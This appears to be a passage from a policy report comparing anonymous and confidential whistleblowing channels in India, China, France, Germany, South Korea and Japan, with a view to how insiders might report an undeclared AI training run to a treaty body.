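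India's central government is stricter. CGCA's *Awareness Building on PIDPI Resolution*, a notice from a government accounts office, states that national policy is to take no action on anonymous or pseudonymous complaints. People can instead complain confidentially under the Public Interest Disclosure and Protection of Informers (PIDPI) resolution. They write to the Central Vigilance Commission (CVC), an anti-corruption body, which keeps their names secret.

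The secrecy depends largely on how the complaint is mailed. The CVC tells people to write "PIDPI" on the envelope, put their name and address only on the letter inside, and leave out documents that would identify them. It uses the address to confirm that the person sent the complaint, and closes the case if no confirmation arrives. India's national audit office, the CAG, runs a similar procedure for its own department and suggests putting one envelope inside another.

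DDA's *PIDPI Complaints (Vigilance)*, guidance from Delhi's development authority, adds that the CVC sends no acknowledgement and advises complainants not to write again, for their own safety. This protects them from being exposed by an intercepted letter but leaves almost no way to ask them follow-up questions. The guidance also says that complainants who cannot avoid including details that identify them may have to use the ordinary complaints portal. That would be a serious problem for the engineer, whose knowledge of one computing cluster may be enough to identify her.

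Such rules could create what looks like a cultural preference. Suppose that in each of two countries 100 people have seen wrongdoing, and that 40 are happy to sign a report and 60 would rather not. The first country's authorities read every report, so their files contain 40 signed reports and 60 unsigned ones. The second country's authorities throw unsigned reports away, so their files contain only signed reports, from the 40 and from anyone among the 60 who signed reluctantly. People in the second country look more willing to give their names, although people in both countries have the same preferences.

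A survey could record the same false difference. Indians who know that the authorities ignore unsigned letters have a practical reason to say they would not send one. China's rules could have a milder effect, because the authorities still accept unsigned reports, but people who sign get a reply and perhaps money. In both countries, respondents who say they would sign may be describing the procedure they know rather than a preference.

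The size of this effect is unknown, and these rules probably had little direct influence on the 942 employees. According to ICAR's *Public Interest Disclosure and Protection of Informers (PIDPI)*, the Indian scheme covers central government staff and companies that the central government owns or controls. The Chinese rules could apply to a manager in a private company who belongs to the Party, but not to ordinary fraud by someone who is not a Party member and does not exercise public power. Employees may still form a general idea of what happens to unsigned letters from how their government handles such letters.

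### Accountants in India, China, Taiwan and the United States

Accountants are a natural group to study because they often come across fraud. But their training covers reporting duties, which makes it hard to separate the influence of law from that of values.

In *The influence of country of origin and espoused national culture on whistleblowing*, Brody, Gupta and Turner gave 432 accounting students in India and the United States a case involving wrongdoing by their immediate supervisor. They measured how much responsibility the students felt towards three parties at different levels of the company's hierarchy, and tested whether the answers depended on the student's country and on three personal values: collectivism, uncertainty avoidance, and what Hofstede calls masculinity, a preference for competition and assertiveness.

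Country and values were both related to whom the students would tell, so the three values cannot fully explain the effect of country. The rest might come from what the students had learned about each country's law, or from power distance. The study did not include power distance among the three values, although it seems the most relevant dimension when someone is deciding whether to go over a supervisor's head. All three parties the students could tell were inside the company, so the study concerns how far up they would report, not whether they would go outside.

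China and Taiwan are useful to compare because they share many traditions but have different laws. In *A Comparative Study of the Propensity of Whistle-Blowing*, Hwang, Chen and colleagues (2014) surveyed people in China, Taiwan and the United States. The Americans were more inclined to report wrongdoing. The Chinese and Taiwanese respondents were more influenced by *guanxi*, a person's network of personal relationships and obligations, and gave more weight to the amount of money involved and the harm to companies and society.

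Clark, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Study of the Whistleblowing Activities*, surveyed 1,541 working adults in China, Taiwan, Russia and the United States and found the same pattern for *guanxi*, which mattered more to the Chinese and Taiwanese than to the Russians or Americans. This is some of the better evidence for a cultural influence, because the Chinese and Taiwanese were similar despite a difference in law. The two studies share an author and use questionnaires the researchers wrote themselves, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

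Clark and colleagues also found that Americans feared retaliation less than any of the other three groups. Stronger legal protection or an easier job market in the United States might explain this. Confucian tradition cannot easily explain it, since it would not account for the Russians' greater fear.

Confucian tradition does not necessarily discourage reporting. For *Confucian culture and whistle‐blowing by professional accountants*, Hwang, Staley and colleagues (2008) surveyed current and future accountants in a Chinese society. Most thought a general sense of morality was the main factor encouraging whistleblowing.

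The main findings of these comparisons concern whether people would report, not whom they would tell. *Guanxi* could push employees away from internal reporting or toward it. An employee might avoid a compliance officer who is friendly with the suspect, or might report internally because she knows and trusts the officer. A treaty body therefore cannot infer from a weaker inclination to report in China than in the United States whether Chinese insiders would choose it over an office at home.

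### Outside the company but inside the state

An employee in Shanghai or Mumbai who reports fraud at work to a regulator is sharing information outside the company but within the country. Under an AI treaty, the equivalent would be a laboratory employee reporting to the national authority. None of these surveys covered reporting beyond the national authority to a treaty body.

If someone reports the head of a Chinese discipline body, its staff must send the report directly to the body one level above. But all the levels belong to the same hierarchy. In its circular issuing the rules, the General Office told Party committees to strengthen the Party's unified leadership over discipline work, according to the State Council's website. Sending a report one level up would help the engineer if a local official had hidden the training run from Beijing, but not if the national leadership had approved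 it.

The Indian scheme has a similar limit, because the CVC receives these complaints under a government resolution and investigates officials on the state's behalf. An engineer at an ordinary private laboratory could not even use it to report her employer.

Some people in China and India send tips to the US securities regulator about companies that may have broken American law. The engineer, however, would be accusing her own government of breaking a treaty.

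## France and Germany: the dispute over anonymous hotlines

American securities law also changed how people in Europe could report wrongdoing at work. The United States adopted the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals. Section 301, quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *Whistleblower tracking sheet* (2010), requires the audit committee of a listed company to set up a procedure for the "confidential, anonymous submission" of employees' concerns about accounting or auditing. The act applies to foreign companies too if their shares trade on an American exchange.

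In 2005 the French data protection authority, CNIL, refused to authorise two companies' reporting schemes. In 2021 German politicians and a mass-circulation newspaper attacked a website for anonymous tips about tax evasion, which the newspaper called a "tax Stasi". In both disputes the critics compared reporting to denunciation, which many French and German people associate with dictatorship. The disputes are limited evidence that some cultures reject anonymous reporting, because the critics were regulators, politicians and journalists, none of whom was deciding whether to report an employer.

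### The two schemes that CNIL refused

The two companies were the French subsidiaries of McDonald's and of Exide Technologies, a battery maker. *French Whistleblowers* (2005), a client briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes how each scheme would have worked.

| | Exide | McDonald's |
|---|---|---|
| Who could report | All employees worldwide | About 1,000 employees in France, mostly white-collar |
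| How they reported | Telephone hotline or email | Post or fax |
| Who received the report first | A contractor in the United States | An ethics officer in the United States |
| When the accused would find out | As soon as possible | Within two days |
| How long the company kept the data | One year | Up to five years if disciplinary action followed |

Both schemes covered any alleged breach of the law or the company's ethics rules, well beyond the accounting and auditing complaints that section 301 requires them to cover.

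French law requires CNIL's permission for computerised files that could deprive people of a right or a contract without a basis in law. CNIL decided that the schemes needed permission because a report could lead to a dismissal, and it refused to give it. Latham & Watkins thought this stretched a rule meant mainly to control blacklists.

CNIL feared that schemes for collecting accusations against colleagues could turn into an "organised system of denunciation". It also considered them disproportionate, because French companies could already rely on training, auditors, labour inspectors and the courts to enforce the rules. And it thought them unfair to the accused, who would learn of a report only after the company had recorded it, too late to object.

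According to Latham & Watkins, CNIL treated anonymity only as an aggravating factor, so a scheme that accepted only signed reports might have failed as well. Two of CNIL's three reasons concern the rights of the accused, as one would expect from an authority whose job is to protect people named in files. A French labour inspectorate or financial regulator might have given more weight to the employee who wanted to report.

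### How far the war came into it

The best-known explanation for the French decisions is that anonymous letters reminded people of the German occupation, when some French citizens denounced others to the authorities. The law firm Latham & Watkins suggested this at the time as its own inference, writing that CNIL's reasons "appear to be of historical and philosophical origin" and that denunciation evoked troubled memories of the Second World War.

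CNIL's annual report, *26e rapport d'activité 2005* (2006), uses the word *délation* in its account of the affair. The word means informing for a contemptible motive and is harsher than the English "denunciation". The account does not mention the war, but a French reader could easily have thought of the occupation, and CNIL may have chosen the word for that reason. Still, the legal arguments about proportionality and fairness would make sense in a country that had never been occupied.

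The difference between the French and German authorities' responses to company hotlines in 2005 probably owed more to administrative law than to history. If memories of dictatorship were enough to turn officials against hotlines, the German authorities would probably have objected at least as strongly as the French. Latham & Watkins found no reaction from them by October 2005, and suggested that this was partly because German law required companies to file far less paperwork with data protection authorities. A German company did get into trouble over its hotline, but according to Cooley's *EU opinion on whistleblowers*, this was because it had apparently failed to consult its works council, the body that represents employees.

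### The compromise

The refusals bound only the two companies, but other companies feared they could no longer obey both French and American law. CNIL reports that French companies listed in the United States had to certify that they complied with Sarbanes-Oxley or lose their listing. CNIL contacted the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which replied in August 2005 that American law was flexible and that it wanted to work out acceptable conditions. CNIL also consulted French ministries, employers, trade unions and business ethics groups.

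In November CNIL published guidelines under which companies should limit their schemes to accounting, auditing, banking and corruption, should not encourage anonymous reports, and should tell the accused once they had secured the evidence. In December, just over six months after the refusals, it gave a general authorisation to every scheme that followed them, so a company only had to file a declaration online.

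Hubert Bouchet, the CNIL member responsible for employment, denied that CNIL had reversed its decisions. He was right about the principle, since CNIL still wanted anonymous reports to be the exception. But in May it had objected that the accused would not learn of a report immediately, and in November it let companies delay telling the accused until the evidence was safe. Companies lost the broad scope of their schemes. According to Lexing, a French law firm, the general authorisation let a company record only facts within the permitted areas, with an exception for threats to its vital interests or its employees' safety.

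The French position then spread to the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection authorities. The Working Party used CNIL's documents as the basis for *Avis 1/2006 relatif à l'application des règles de l'UE* (2006), its opinion on company reporting schemes. According to Hogan Lovells's (2006) summary of the opinion, confidential reports from people who gave their names should be the rule and anonymous reports the exception.

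*Whistleblower systems European Union* lists the Working Party's arguments against anonymous reporting: someone might still work out who sent the report, the company might be unable to check the accusation without asking further questions, and anonymous reports would damage the working climate by creating a "culture of denunciation". Only the last argument is about culture. Two-way anonymous contact largely solves the second problem.

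According to Pinsent Masons' *Privacy rights of whistleblowers and their accused*, the Working Party found that cultural differences within the EU made general guidance on whistleblowing impractical, so it concentrated on areas such as accounting where new laws had made guidance urgent.

The Americans worried that Europe was discouraging the anonymous reporting channels that US law required. In July 2006, Peter Schaar of the Working Party wrote to the SEC in response to a request to clarify whether the opinion would discourage anonymous reports about accounting. Compliance Week published part of his letter. In practice, a company could satisfy both sides by accepting anonymous reports without inviting them.

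Like the Chinese and Indian rules on unsigned letters, the compromise could create a false impression of a cultural preference. If hotline records from those years show fewer anonymous reports in France than in the United States, the guidelines could be part of the reason.

### The German "tax Stasi"

In August 2021 the German state of Baden-Württemberg launched a website for anonymous tips about tax evasion. The state's finance minister, Danyal Bayaz, belonged to the Green party, and a federal election was a few weeks away.

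DW's *Germany* (2021) reports the reaction to the tax fraud reporting site. The newspaper *Bild* called it a "Tax-Stasi", after the East German secret police, who used people's friends and neighbours as informants. Christian Lindner, leader of the pro-business Free Democrats, accused the state of inciting neighbours to denounce one another, and a leading Christian Democrat made a similar charge. Robert Habeck, co-leader of the Greens, replied that the comparison trivialised a dictatorship. The Local's *Plan for tax fraud denunciation website in Germany causes uproar* says that anonymous denunciation also recalls Nazi rule.

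The comparison with the Stasi is weaker than it sounds. The Stasi recruited its informants and knew who they were, so by this report's definitions they were confidential sources, not anonymous ones. People feared them because they reported on private lives and political opinions to a state that no court could restrain. A tip about unpaid tax, by contrast, goes to an office whose decisions the taxpayer can challenge in court.

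DW notes that people in Germany could already send anonymous tips by post, email or telephone, but that these often lacked important details. The website let officials ask the sender questions. The same state's police had used a similar system since 2012, at first for corruption and economic crime, according to *Anonymes Hinweisgebersystem wird erweitert* (2020) by BDK, an association of detectives. BDK welcomed plans to extend the system.

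It is unclear why the tax site caused an uproar when the practice was already familiar. One possible reason is the election, which gave the Greens' rivals a motive to attack. Another is that the site invited tips about ordinary taxpayers, who could imagine a neighbour reporting them, whereas the police system was first meant for corruption and business crime. Lindner's complaint was about neighbours and did not mention employees who report their companies.

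Despite the uproar, a document of the Bremische Bürgerschaft, the state parliament of Bremen, recommends a similar site for Bremen's tax offices, which already took anonymous tips by email and telephone. It cites the Baden-Württemberg finance ministry's finding that the new site had advantages over older channels that did not allow questions, though the ministry was evaluating its own project.

### Transparency International's reply

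The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International supported the site, arguing in *Anonymous whistleblower reports support civil courage* that whistleblowers differ from snitches because they speak up in the public interest, often against people more powerful than themselves. If they can withhold their names, they have less to fear and more of them may come forward.

Its main example is Pav Gill, a senior lawyer at the Asia-Pacific branch of the German payments company Wirecard. He suspected fraudulent accounting and reported it internally under his own name. The company took away his duties and then forced him out, so he went to a journalist. Wirecard later collapsed. Gill could not find another job in Singapore and had to move abroad.

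His case shows that named reporting can harm the reporter, but not that anonymity would have protected him. Transparency International accepts that a reporter's identity may be hard to hide when only a few people know the facts, and a senior lawyer asking about the accounts would have been an obvious suspect. The organisation also claims that false or trivial reports are rare and easy to filter out, but gives no figures.

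In the organisation's 2021 survey of EU citizens, only 47 per cent felt that they could report corruption safely, and 45 per cent feared reprisals. These answers weaken the argument that Europeans stay silent because they despise informers. But many people may both dislike informing and be afraid, and we cannot tell from these figures which matters more.

### What the law now allows

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive lets each member state decide whether anonymous reports must be accepted, so it did not settle the argument about anonymity. But it protects people who report anonymously and suffer retaliation after someone identifies them. It is firmer on external reporting, because Article 10 gives people in every member state the right to report directly to a designated authority.

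France's data protection authority told companies not to encourage anonymous reports. According to Transparency International, France has since decided to accept them. A 2022 law also removed the rule that whistleblowers normally had to report internally first.

Germany was more hesitant about anonymous reporting. When Transparency International wrote its reply, the draft German law did not require anyone to accept anonymous reports. The final law, the Whistleblower Protection Act, took effect in July 2023. Under the Act, companies should process anonymous reports but do not have to provide a channel designed for anonymity.

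The act also created a federal office for external reports, and a regulation required the office to offer two-way anonymous contact by July 2024. Less than three years after the quarrel over the tax site, the federal government was running the same kind of system for reports about employers.

*Die Institutionalisierung externen Whistleblowings in Deutschland durch die externe Meldestelle des Bundes* (Kölbel, 2025) explains that the German law lets employees choose freely between an internal office and a designated external one, but does not protect them if they go instead to the police, a prosecutor or an ordinary supervisory authority. Under older case law, employees who do so generally must have tried their employer first. Two people who report the same crime to different state offices could therefore receive different protection. An insider who wrote to an AI treaty body would face the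 same problem unless her country's law named that body as a permitted recipient.

### How many Germans withhold their names

The new federal office's records help show whether people who report wrongdoing share the politicians' dislike of anonymity. Kölbel analysed the records from July 2023 to December 2024. Of the 2,212 reports the office received, 58.5 per cent came from people whose names it did not know.

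| Period | Reports | Reports without a name | Share without a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | 410 | 162 | 40% |
| January to June 2024 | 744 | 382 | 51% |
| July to December 2024 | 1,058 | 750 | 71% |

Most people who first reported anonymously stayed anonymous. In a sample of 272 reports, the office knew the names of 110 senders, and only two of them had revealed themselves after their first message.

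The largest increase came after the office introduced two-way anonymous contact in July 2024. Kölbel doubts that the new system explains much of it, because the form changed little and few people would think ahead to follow-up questions when deciding whether to sign. He attributes the rise mainly to the preferences of the people reporting. He may be right, but the figures come from a single office with nothing to compare it to, so they cannot rule out a larger effect from the new system.

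A change in how the office counts reports may also have contributed to the rise. In October 2024 it stopped counting messages from people who obviously had no work connection to the case, such as someone who had noticed a problem in their neighbourhood. The share of such reports fell from 33 per cent in the first half of 2024 to 10 per cent in the second. These people have no employer to fear and may be more willing to give their names. If all of them had done so, the share of unnamed reports among everyone else would have been 77 per cent in the first half of the year and 78 per cent in the second. That is an extreme assumption, and the counting change would not explain the earlier rise between 2023 and 2024. Still, the jump in unnamed reports from 51 to 71 per cent may exaggerate any change in what people wanted.

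Even the lowest share in the table, 40 per cent, is hard to reconcile with the idea that Germans find anonymous reporting unacceptable. About six in ten of those who reported were current or former employees of the organisation concerned. The number of reports also kept growing. The Externe Meldestelle des Bundes' annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025), records more than 1,400 in the first half of 2025.

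According to the office's report, some people who report anonymously never return to read the questions the office sends them. The office then cannot find out which details might reveal who they are, and because it has to protect their identity, it often cannot pass their report on to another authority. A treaty body would face a harder version of this problem, since it would probably have to show some of its evidence to the accused state.

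### A public norm and a private choice

Like other usage records, the German figures leave out people who stayed silent, including any who think informing is shameful. Kölbel's review of earlier research suggests that most insiders who know of wrongdoing do not report it outside the organisation, and that the share who do is somewhere between a few per cent and the low double digits. Dislike of informing could therefore still be widespread. The figures show only that many of those who report to an outside authority would rather not give their names.

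A person can share a public norm, meaning what people in a society openly praise or condemn, and still break it when the wrongdoing is serious enough. An employee may agree with a politician who attacks anonymous denunciation, and then find out that her employer is falsifying safety tests. If she reports it, she has to think about her job and what her colleagues would call her.

A strong norm against informing could even make anonymous reporting more common among those who report. Where people despise informers rather than admire whistleblowers, a reporter who gives her name risks her reputation as well as her job, and anonymity protects both. This would fit the survey of South Korean police officers, in which the approval of family, friends and colleagues mattered for external reporting. Neither that survey nor the German records test the idea directly, because nobody asked the people who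 reported what they thought of informers.

The norm still matters because officials can turn it into law. In 2005 CNIL's decisions affected which channels French employees had, regardless of what those employees preferred. A state's negotiators may object to an anonymous treaty channel because their citizens find denunciation repugnant. They may be right about public opinion, but that is weak evidence of whether an engineer who has found an undeclared training run would use the channel.

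The history behind the objection also applies only partly to a treaty channel. The Stasi collected reports about citizens for the state, whereas the engineer would be reporting the state itself. The French memory is closer in one respect, because some wartime letters went to a foreign power. A government that wanted to discredit the engineer could compare her report to those letters, even if it had agreed to the inspections her report would help.

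## South Korea and Japan: reporting through a lawyer, and whom workers would tell first

Germany's federal office often loses touch with people who report anonymously, and can then do little with their reports. South Korea has tried to avoid this by letting a lawyer file the report without naming the client. Japan has mainly put new duties on employers. South Korea and Japan both have a reputation for group loyalty, which makes them a useful test of how fixed reporting habits are. If many more people reported after the reforms, it would be hard to argue that culture alone had kept them quiet.

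### How a Korean lawyer files a report

Under South Korea's 2011 Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act, a whistleblower ordinarily sends evidence and their personal details to the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission (ACRC) or another designated body, such as an investigative agency. According to Asia Economy, a Korean business newspaper, the whistleblower's identity is confidential from the moment of the report. But officials still know the name and could leak it.

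Proxy reporting puts a lawyer between the insider and the Commission. Choi dates it to October 2018 in *GKL Introduces 'Safe Report Lawyer' System*. The insider takes her evidence to the lawyer, who learns who she is and can advise her on whether the law covers her case. The lawyer then files the report with the Commission in the lawyer's name instead of hers. Officials can put any questions to the lawyer.

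The cost of a lawyer could deter the people with most to lose. Since 2019 the Commission has run a panel of advisory lawyers whom insiders can use free of charge, according to Asia Economy. News 1st's *Heard About Korea's 'No Name, No Fear' System?* (2026), an article by a Sri Lankan broadcaster, also reports that the Commission covers the legal costs. To recover a mistaken payment, the Commission writes to the lawyer, who has at least 30 days to repay it, according to Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2025* (2025). If these rules cover proxy reports, as seems likely, the Commission can recover the money without contacting the reporter.

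Rewards are more complicated, because the Commission has to know that the person claiming one is the person who reported. It can pay up to 3 billion won (roughly $2 million) for a corruption report that recovers or saves public money (Kim, Lee and colleagues 2026, *Anti-Corruption 2026*). For public-interest reports that recover nothing but still do some good, the limit is 200 million won, according to Asia Economy. Reporters can also claim for medical bills and lost wages. Somebody therefore has to keep a record that links the name to the report. If only the lawyer has it, the reporter's anonymity depends on how secure the lawyer's files are and how well the law protects professional secrecy. If the authorities hold a sealed copy, anonymity depends on who can order them to open it.

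Protection from retaliation is even harder to combine with secrecy. A lawyer can keep an engineer's name secret while the authorities investigate. But if her employer guesses that she made the report and dismisses her, she will probably have to identify herself to get her job back, because the employer must be told whom to reinstate.

### Who can use it

At first the scheme covered only public-interest reports, which concern breaches of listed laws on matters such as health, safety, the environment and fair competition. The list grew from 180 laws in 2011 to 497 by the time of ACRC's *Whistleblower Protection Practice in the Republic of Korea* (2025). An engineer who found an undeclared training run could use the scheme only if her government had made such runs an offence under one of the listed laws.

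In November 2021, a National Assembly committee approved extending reporting through a lawyer from public interest reports to corruption reports, according to Asia Economy's *Corruption Acts Can Also Be Reported by Lawyers Like Public Interest Reports*. By July 2026, News 1st was describing a scheme open to people reporting corruption.

Some organisations have copied the idea for internal reports. Grand Korea Leisure, a casino operator, appointed outside lawyers to advise employees and, if necessary, pass their complaints to its audit office. Gwangjin-gu, a district of Seoul, did the same for its staff. By Vandekerckhove's test these are internal channels, since the report ends up with the employer. Their independence also depends on the lawyer's. According to Asia Economy's *Gwangjin-gu Operates 'Safe Lawyer' for Proxy Reports on Power Abuse and Corruption*, the two lawyers the district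 appointed were its own legal advisers, so an employee might reasonably wonder whose side they would take in a dispute.

In its 2023 commentary on the Act, the Commission says that the Korean public still sees whistleblowers as "traitors", whatever the outcome of their reports. That stigma could help explain why the South Korean students surveyed by Park and colleagues leaned towards anonymity, and it suggests there should be some demand for lawyers who withhold the whistleblower's name.

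### Why the Korean totals say little about insiders

At first sight the scheme looks like a great success. Asia Economy's *202,000 Public Interest Reports in 2019 Confirmed Suspicions* gives the number of public-interest reports that public bodies received:

| Year | Reports |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 418,182 |
| 2018 | 1,663,445 |
| 2019 | 2,800,892 |

The total number of reports rose by 68 per cent in 2019, the first full year of proxy reporting, but it includes reports of every kind, and most probably did not come from insiders. Lawfact, a Korean legal news site, breaks down a total of about 1.68 million reports, close to the figure for 2018. Four in five concerned safety, and fewer than 1 per cent concerned fair competition, where one would expect many reports from employees about their own companies.

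Some of the people sending these reports did it for a living. Koreans call them "paparazzi", and they look for minor offences to collect rewards. Reports fell in 2015 after the authorities limited each person to ten payments. So rewards affect the number of reports, but someone who reports strangers for a living is in a very different position from an employee who reports her own firm.

Asia Economy attributes the growth since 2011 to the longer list of laws. This is plausible for the whole period but less so for 2019, because the list had grown only from 279 laws in 2016 to 284 in 2018. A few new laws could still matter a lot if ordinary people often see them broken. The Commission had also been promoting the system, which may have brought in people who hadn't known about it.

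Reports under South Korea's anti-graft law, which bans improper favours and gifts to officials, moved in the opposite direction from public-interest reports. They rose from 1,568 in 2017 to more than 4,000 in 2018 before eventually falling to a record low, according to Asia Economy's *Last Year's Reports of Violations of the Anti-Graft Act Hit Record Low*. Proxy reporting can't have caused the jump, because it began late in 2018 and did not yet cover corruption. It also did not prevent the decline. Whether the reform appears to have worked therefore depends on which type of report is counted.

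In its report on 2019, ACRC says that it strengthened proxy reporting to protect "courageous whistleblowers", and it takes some of the credit for South Korea's position on Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. That index measures perceived corruption in a country's public sector, so it doesn't show how many insiders have used a lawyer. Comparing the yearly number of proxy reports with the number of insiders who reported under their own names would be far more informative.

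### Japanese workers who do not know whom to tell

Japan has better evidence about what workers think. In November 2023 the Consumer Affairs Agency, which is responsible for the country's whistleblower law, surveyed 10,000 workers online, aged 15 to 79, at companies with at least three employees. The Japan Times (2024) reports that only 11.9 per cent knew the whistleblower protection system well and another 26.7 per cent knew it to some extent, about 18 years after the law took effect.

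Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency asked people to imagine seeing a serious breach of the law at work. Among those who said they would not report it or seek advice, the most common reason was not knowing whom to tell. The agency's study group (2024), which used the survey to propose changes to the law, reports that 31.7 per cent of those who said "probably not" gave this reason, as did 50.6 per cent of those who said "definitely not".

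This isn't what we would expect if loyalty or respect for hierarchy were the main obstacle. But "I don't know whom to tell" is also an easy answer for someone who doesn't want to admit fear or has never seriously thought about reporting. The people most determined to stay silent gave it most often, and they may have had the least interest in finding out whom to tell.

Of the people willing to report to their employer, 62.6 per cent wanted to do so anonymously. When asked why, 57.4 per cent said they feared they would suffer for it, for example by being transferred to another post. And 44.1 per cent worried that, even if they could trust the hotline, someone else involved would let their boss find out who they were. A promise of confidentiality from hotline staff would not remove that worry.

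*Whistleblowing and Compliance in Japan* (2026), by the hotline company NAVEX, uses culture to explain why Japanese hotlines receive fewer reports than the world average and more anonymous ones. It describes Japanese organisations as loyal hierarchies that value harmony and prefer to settle conflicts internally before anyone makes a formal report. This explanation may be partly right, but fear of a punitive transfer would also lead employees to report less and to do so anonymously, and the agency's survey shows that many do expect such a transfer. NAVEX also sells hotlines, and it infers the culture from the same reporting figures it uses the culture to explain.

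The survey also found a very strong link between knowing about internal reporting systems and using them:

| | Know the system well | Do not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Would report a serious breach | 53.7% | 9.2% |
| Have reported a breach at work | 18.3% | 1.8% |

Three-quarters of those who knew the system well had learnt about it through training or notices at work. The study group concluded that more people would report if employers publicised their systems better. They may be right, but some people could know the system well because they had already reported, since anyone who uses a hotline has to learn how it works. Employers who train their staff may also treat whistleblowers better in other ways. A fairer test would be to train staff in some offices and not in others, then compare the number of reports.

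When the Consumer Affairs Agency surveyed Japanese workers in October 2010, about 14 per cent knew the whistleblower law well or to some extent. Awareness seems to have almost tripled by 2023, although the agency's wording changed. In 2010, 10.4 per cent of workers said they would report a breach and another 45.8 per cent said that in principle they would, so a majority were willing to report, at least in theory, although most had never heard of the law.

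### What Japanese law asks of reporters and employers

Japan passed its Whistleblower Protection Act in 2004, after scandals over mislabelled food and concealed product recalls. Many of these had come to light because somebody inside the company told somebody outside it. The Act nevertheless makes external reporting harder than internal reporting. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *公益通報者保護法（平成16年法律第122号）の概要* (2026), an outline of the amended law, sets out what a worker needs in order to be protected:

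- To report to her employer, she only has to suspect a breach.
- To report to a government authority, she needs reasonable grounds for her belief, such as having seen the breach or having evidence. If she only suspects it, she must submit a written report with her name on it.
- To report to a journalist or another outsider, she needs reasonable grounds and a further reason, for example that she would face retaliation if she reported internally.

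The second condition affects whether people give their names. A Japanese worker with a suspicion but no proof must give her name when she reports to the authorities, or she loses the law's protection. In South Korea, a worker can report under her lawyer's name instead. Japan's rule, like India's refusal of unsigned complaints, could make people look more willing to give their names than they are. It also gives a Japanese worker who wants to stay anonymous a reason to start with her employer, whatever she thinks of harmony and hierarchy.

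Parliament eased the conditions for external reports in 2020, adding the option of a signed report based on suspicion. It also required employers with more than 300 workers to set up an internal reporting system and appoint people to run it. Those people can be fined if they reveal a reporter's name. These changes took effect in June 2022.

Many employers did not take them very seriously. In a later survey, 10.7 per cent of unlisted companies covered by the duty said they knew about it but had not appointed anyone. About half of these said that they shared information with supervisors and others, and that this caused no particular inconvenience. This may well have been a problem for employees, who often wanted to keep their names from their supervisors.

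### The amendment of 2025

Parliament amended the Act again in June 2025. The changes take effect on 1 December 2026, according to a Consumer Affairs Agency notice of May 2026.

The biggest change concerns retaliation. A manager who dismisses or disciplines a worker for reporting can be jailed for up to six months or fined up to 300,000 yen (roughly $2,000), and the company can be fined up to 30 million yen. If a worker is dismissed or disciplined within a year of reporting, the courts will presume that the report was the reason unless the employer proves otherwise. Until now the worker has had to prove the connection. The government's outline of the bill (2025) has a separate provision for employers who dismiss a worker after learning that the worker reported externally. The bill also lets the government inspect employers with more than 300 workers and order them to appoint someone to handle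 reports.

These protections also apply to external reports, but the conditions for making one stay the same. The amendment also forbids employers to obstruct a report without good reason, for example by making workers promise not to report, and such promises will be void. The study group thought a company would have good reason to ask its staff not to discuss a breach with outsiders if it was properly investigating the breach, but not if it was hiding it. Workers may find it difficult to tell which their company is doing.

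The amendment also bars employers from trying to identify a reporter without good reason. They can still interview staff and collect documents to find out whether the allegation is true. They may ask a reporter which department she works in if they could not otherwise check her allegation. But they may not ask people around the office whether they sent the report.

The study group advised against punishing employers who break this rule. It argued that a search which leads to no retaliation is not serious enough to be a crime, and that the threat of prosecution might frighten honest investigators. It had found no other major developed country that bans such searches, let alone punishes them. The ban is therefore unusual but fairly weak, and it doesn't stop colleagues from working out for themselves who made the report.

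Two of the study group's discussions bear on the engineer with the cluster records. Some members wanted to protect workers who copy documents to prove a breach, but others feared leaks of company secrets, and the group left the question for later. It also considered whether public servants who report wrongdoing should be immune from prosecution for breaking secrecy. The group generally thought that a crime does not deserve protection as an official secret, but it recorded one opinion that some national security information might have to stay secret even when it reveals a crime. A government could make that argument about an undeclared military training run, much as it could invoke the security exceptions in the EU's whistleblower directive.

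### Whether use rose after the reforms

The 2025 amendment has not yet taken effect, so the best evidence for Japan comes from the agency's surveys of employers before and after the 2022 reform, in the financial years 2016 and 2023.

| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers with more than 300 workers that have an internal reporting system | 82.0% | 91.5% |
| Employers with 300 workers or fewer that have one | 26.3% | 46.9% |
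| Employers with a system that discover wrongdoing through internal reports | 58.8% | 76.8% |

Large companies also received more reports. In 2023 more than half of those with over 3,000 workers received over 30 a year, up from less than half in 2016. Use remained very uneven, however, and 30 per cent of all employers with a system had received no reports in a year.

Answering was voluntary, and the agency's summary of the employer survey (2024) gives response rates of 30 to 38 per cent. The study group warns that companies with good systems may have been more likely to reply. If this was equally true in 2016, the rise could still be real, but the new duty may have made companies without a system more reluctant to answer in 2023.

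It is also unclear how much of the change the law caused. It required employers with more than 300 workers to set up a reporting system, while smaller employers only had to make an effort. Yet the share with a system rose by 20.6 percentage points among smaller employers and by only 9.5 points among larger ones. Part of the reason is that most large employers already had a system, so their share had less room to rise. The share without one fell by about half among large employers and by just over a quarter among smaller ones. The law probably helped, but something else was also leading companies to set up systems. For example, investors had begun to ask about them.

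The kinds of reports may have changed too. Inquiries into recent company scandals found that many employees thought the hotline was for harassment complaints. If such complaints account for most of the increase, we can't infer much from it about whether people would expose a fraud their directors had approved. Some people may also have started using a hotline instead of telling a trusted manager, which would raise the hotline's figures without bringing more wrongdoing to light.

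Even so, the Japanese figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that culture sets a low and permanent limit on reporting. Large companies went from receiving few reports to receiving rather more in seven years, which is a short time for a country's values to change. The Korean totals are only weak evidence for the same conclusion, because so few of the reports seem to involve insiders.

Reporting can rise without any change in people's preferences, though. If most Japanese workers have always wanted to report internally and without giving their names, more of them will report once their employer opens an anonymous hotline. So the reforms are better evidence that the level of reporting can change than that preferences between channels can. To test whether those preferences change, researchers would need to know whether the share of people who go outside their employer, or who withhold their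 names, changes when the law makes it safer to report internally or to give a name.

Researchers could test this after Japan's next reform takes effect in December 2026. The penalties for retaliation will protect workers at companies of every size, but the government's new inspection powers will cover only employers with more than 300 workers. If named reports grew faster at companies just above that threshold than at companies just below it, the inspections would be the most likely reason, because workers in both groups share a national culture and much the same law.

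## Company hotlines and the US securities regulator: what people in different countries do

The counts from Japanese employers show that reporting can rise within a few years, but they cover only one country. Companies around the world also count the reports that reach their hotlines, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) counts the tips it receives, including those from abroad. Both sets of records cover many countries and show what people did rather than what they said they would do.

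### The largest collection of hotline reports

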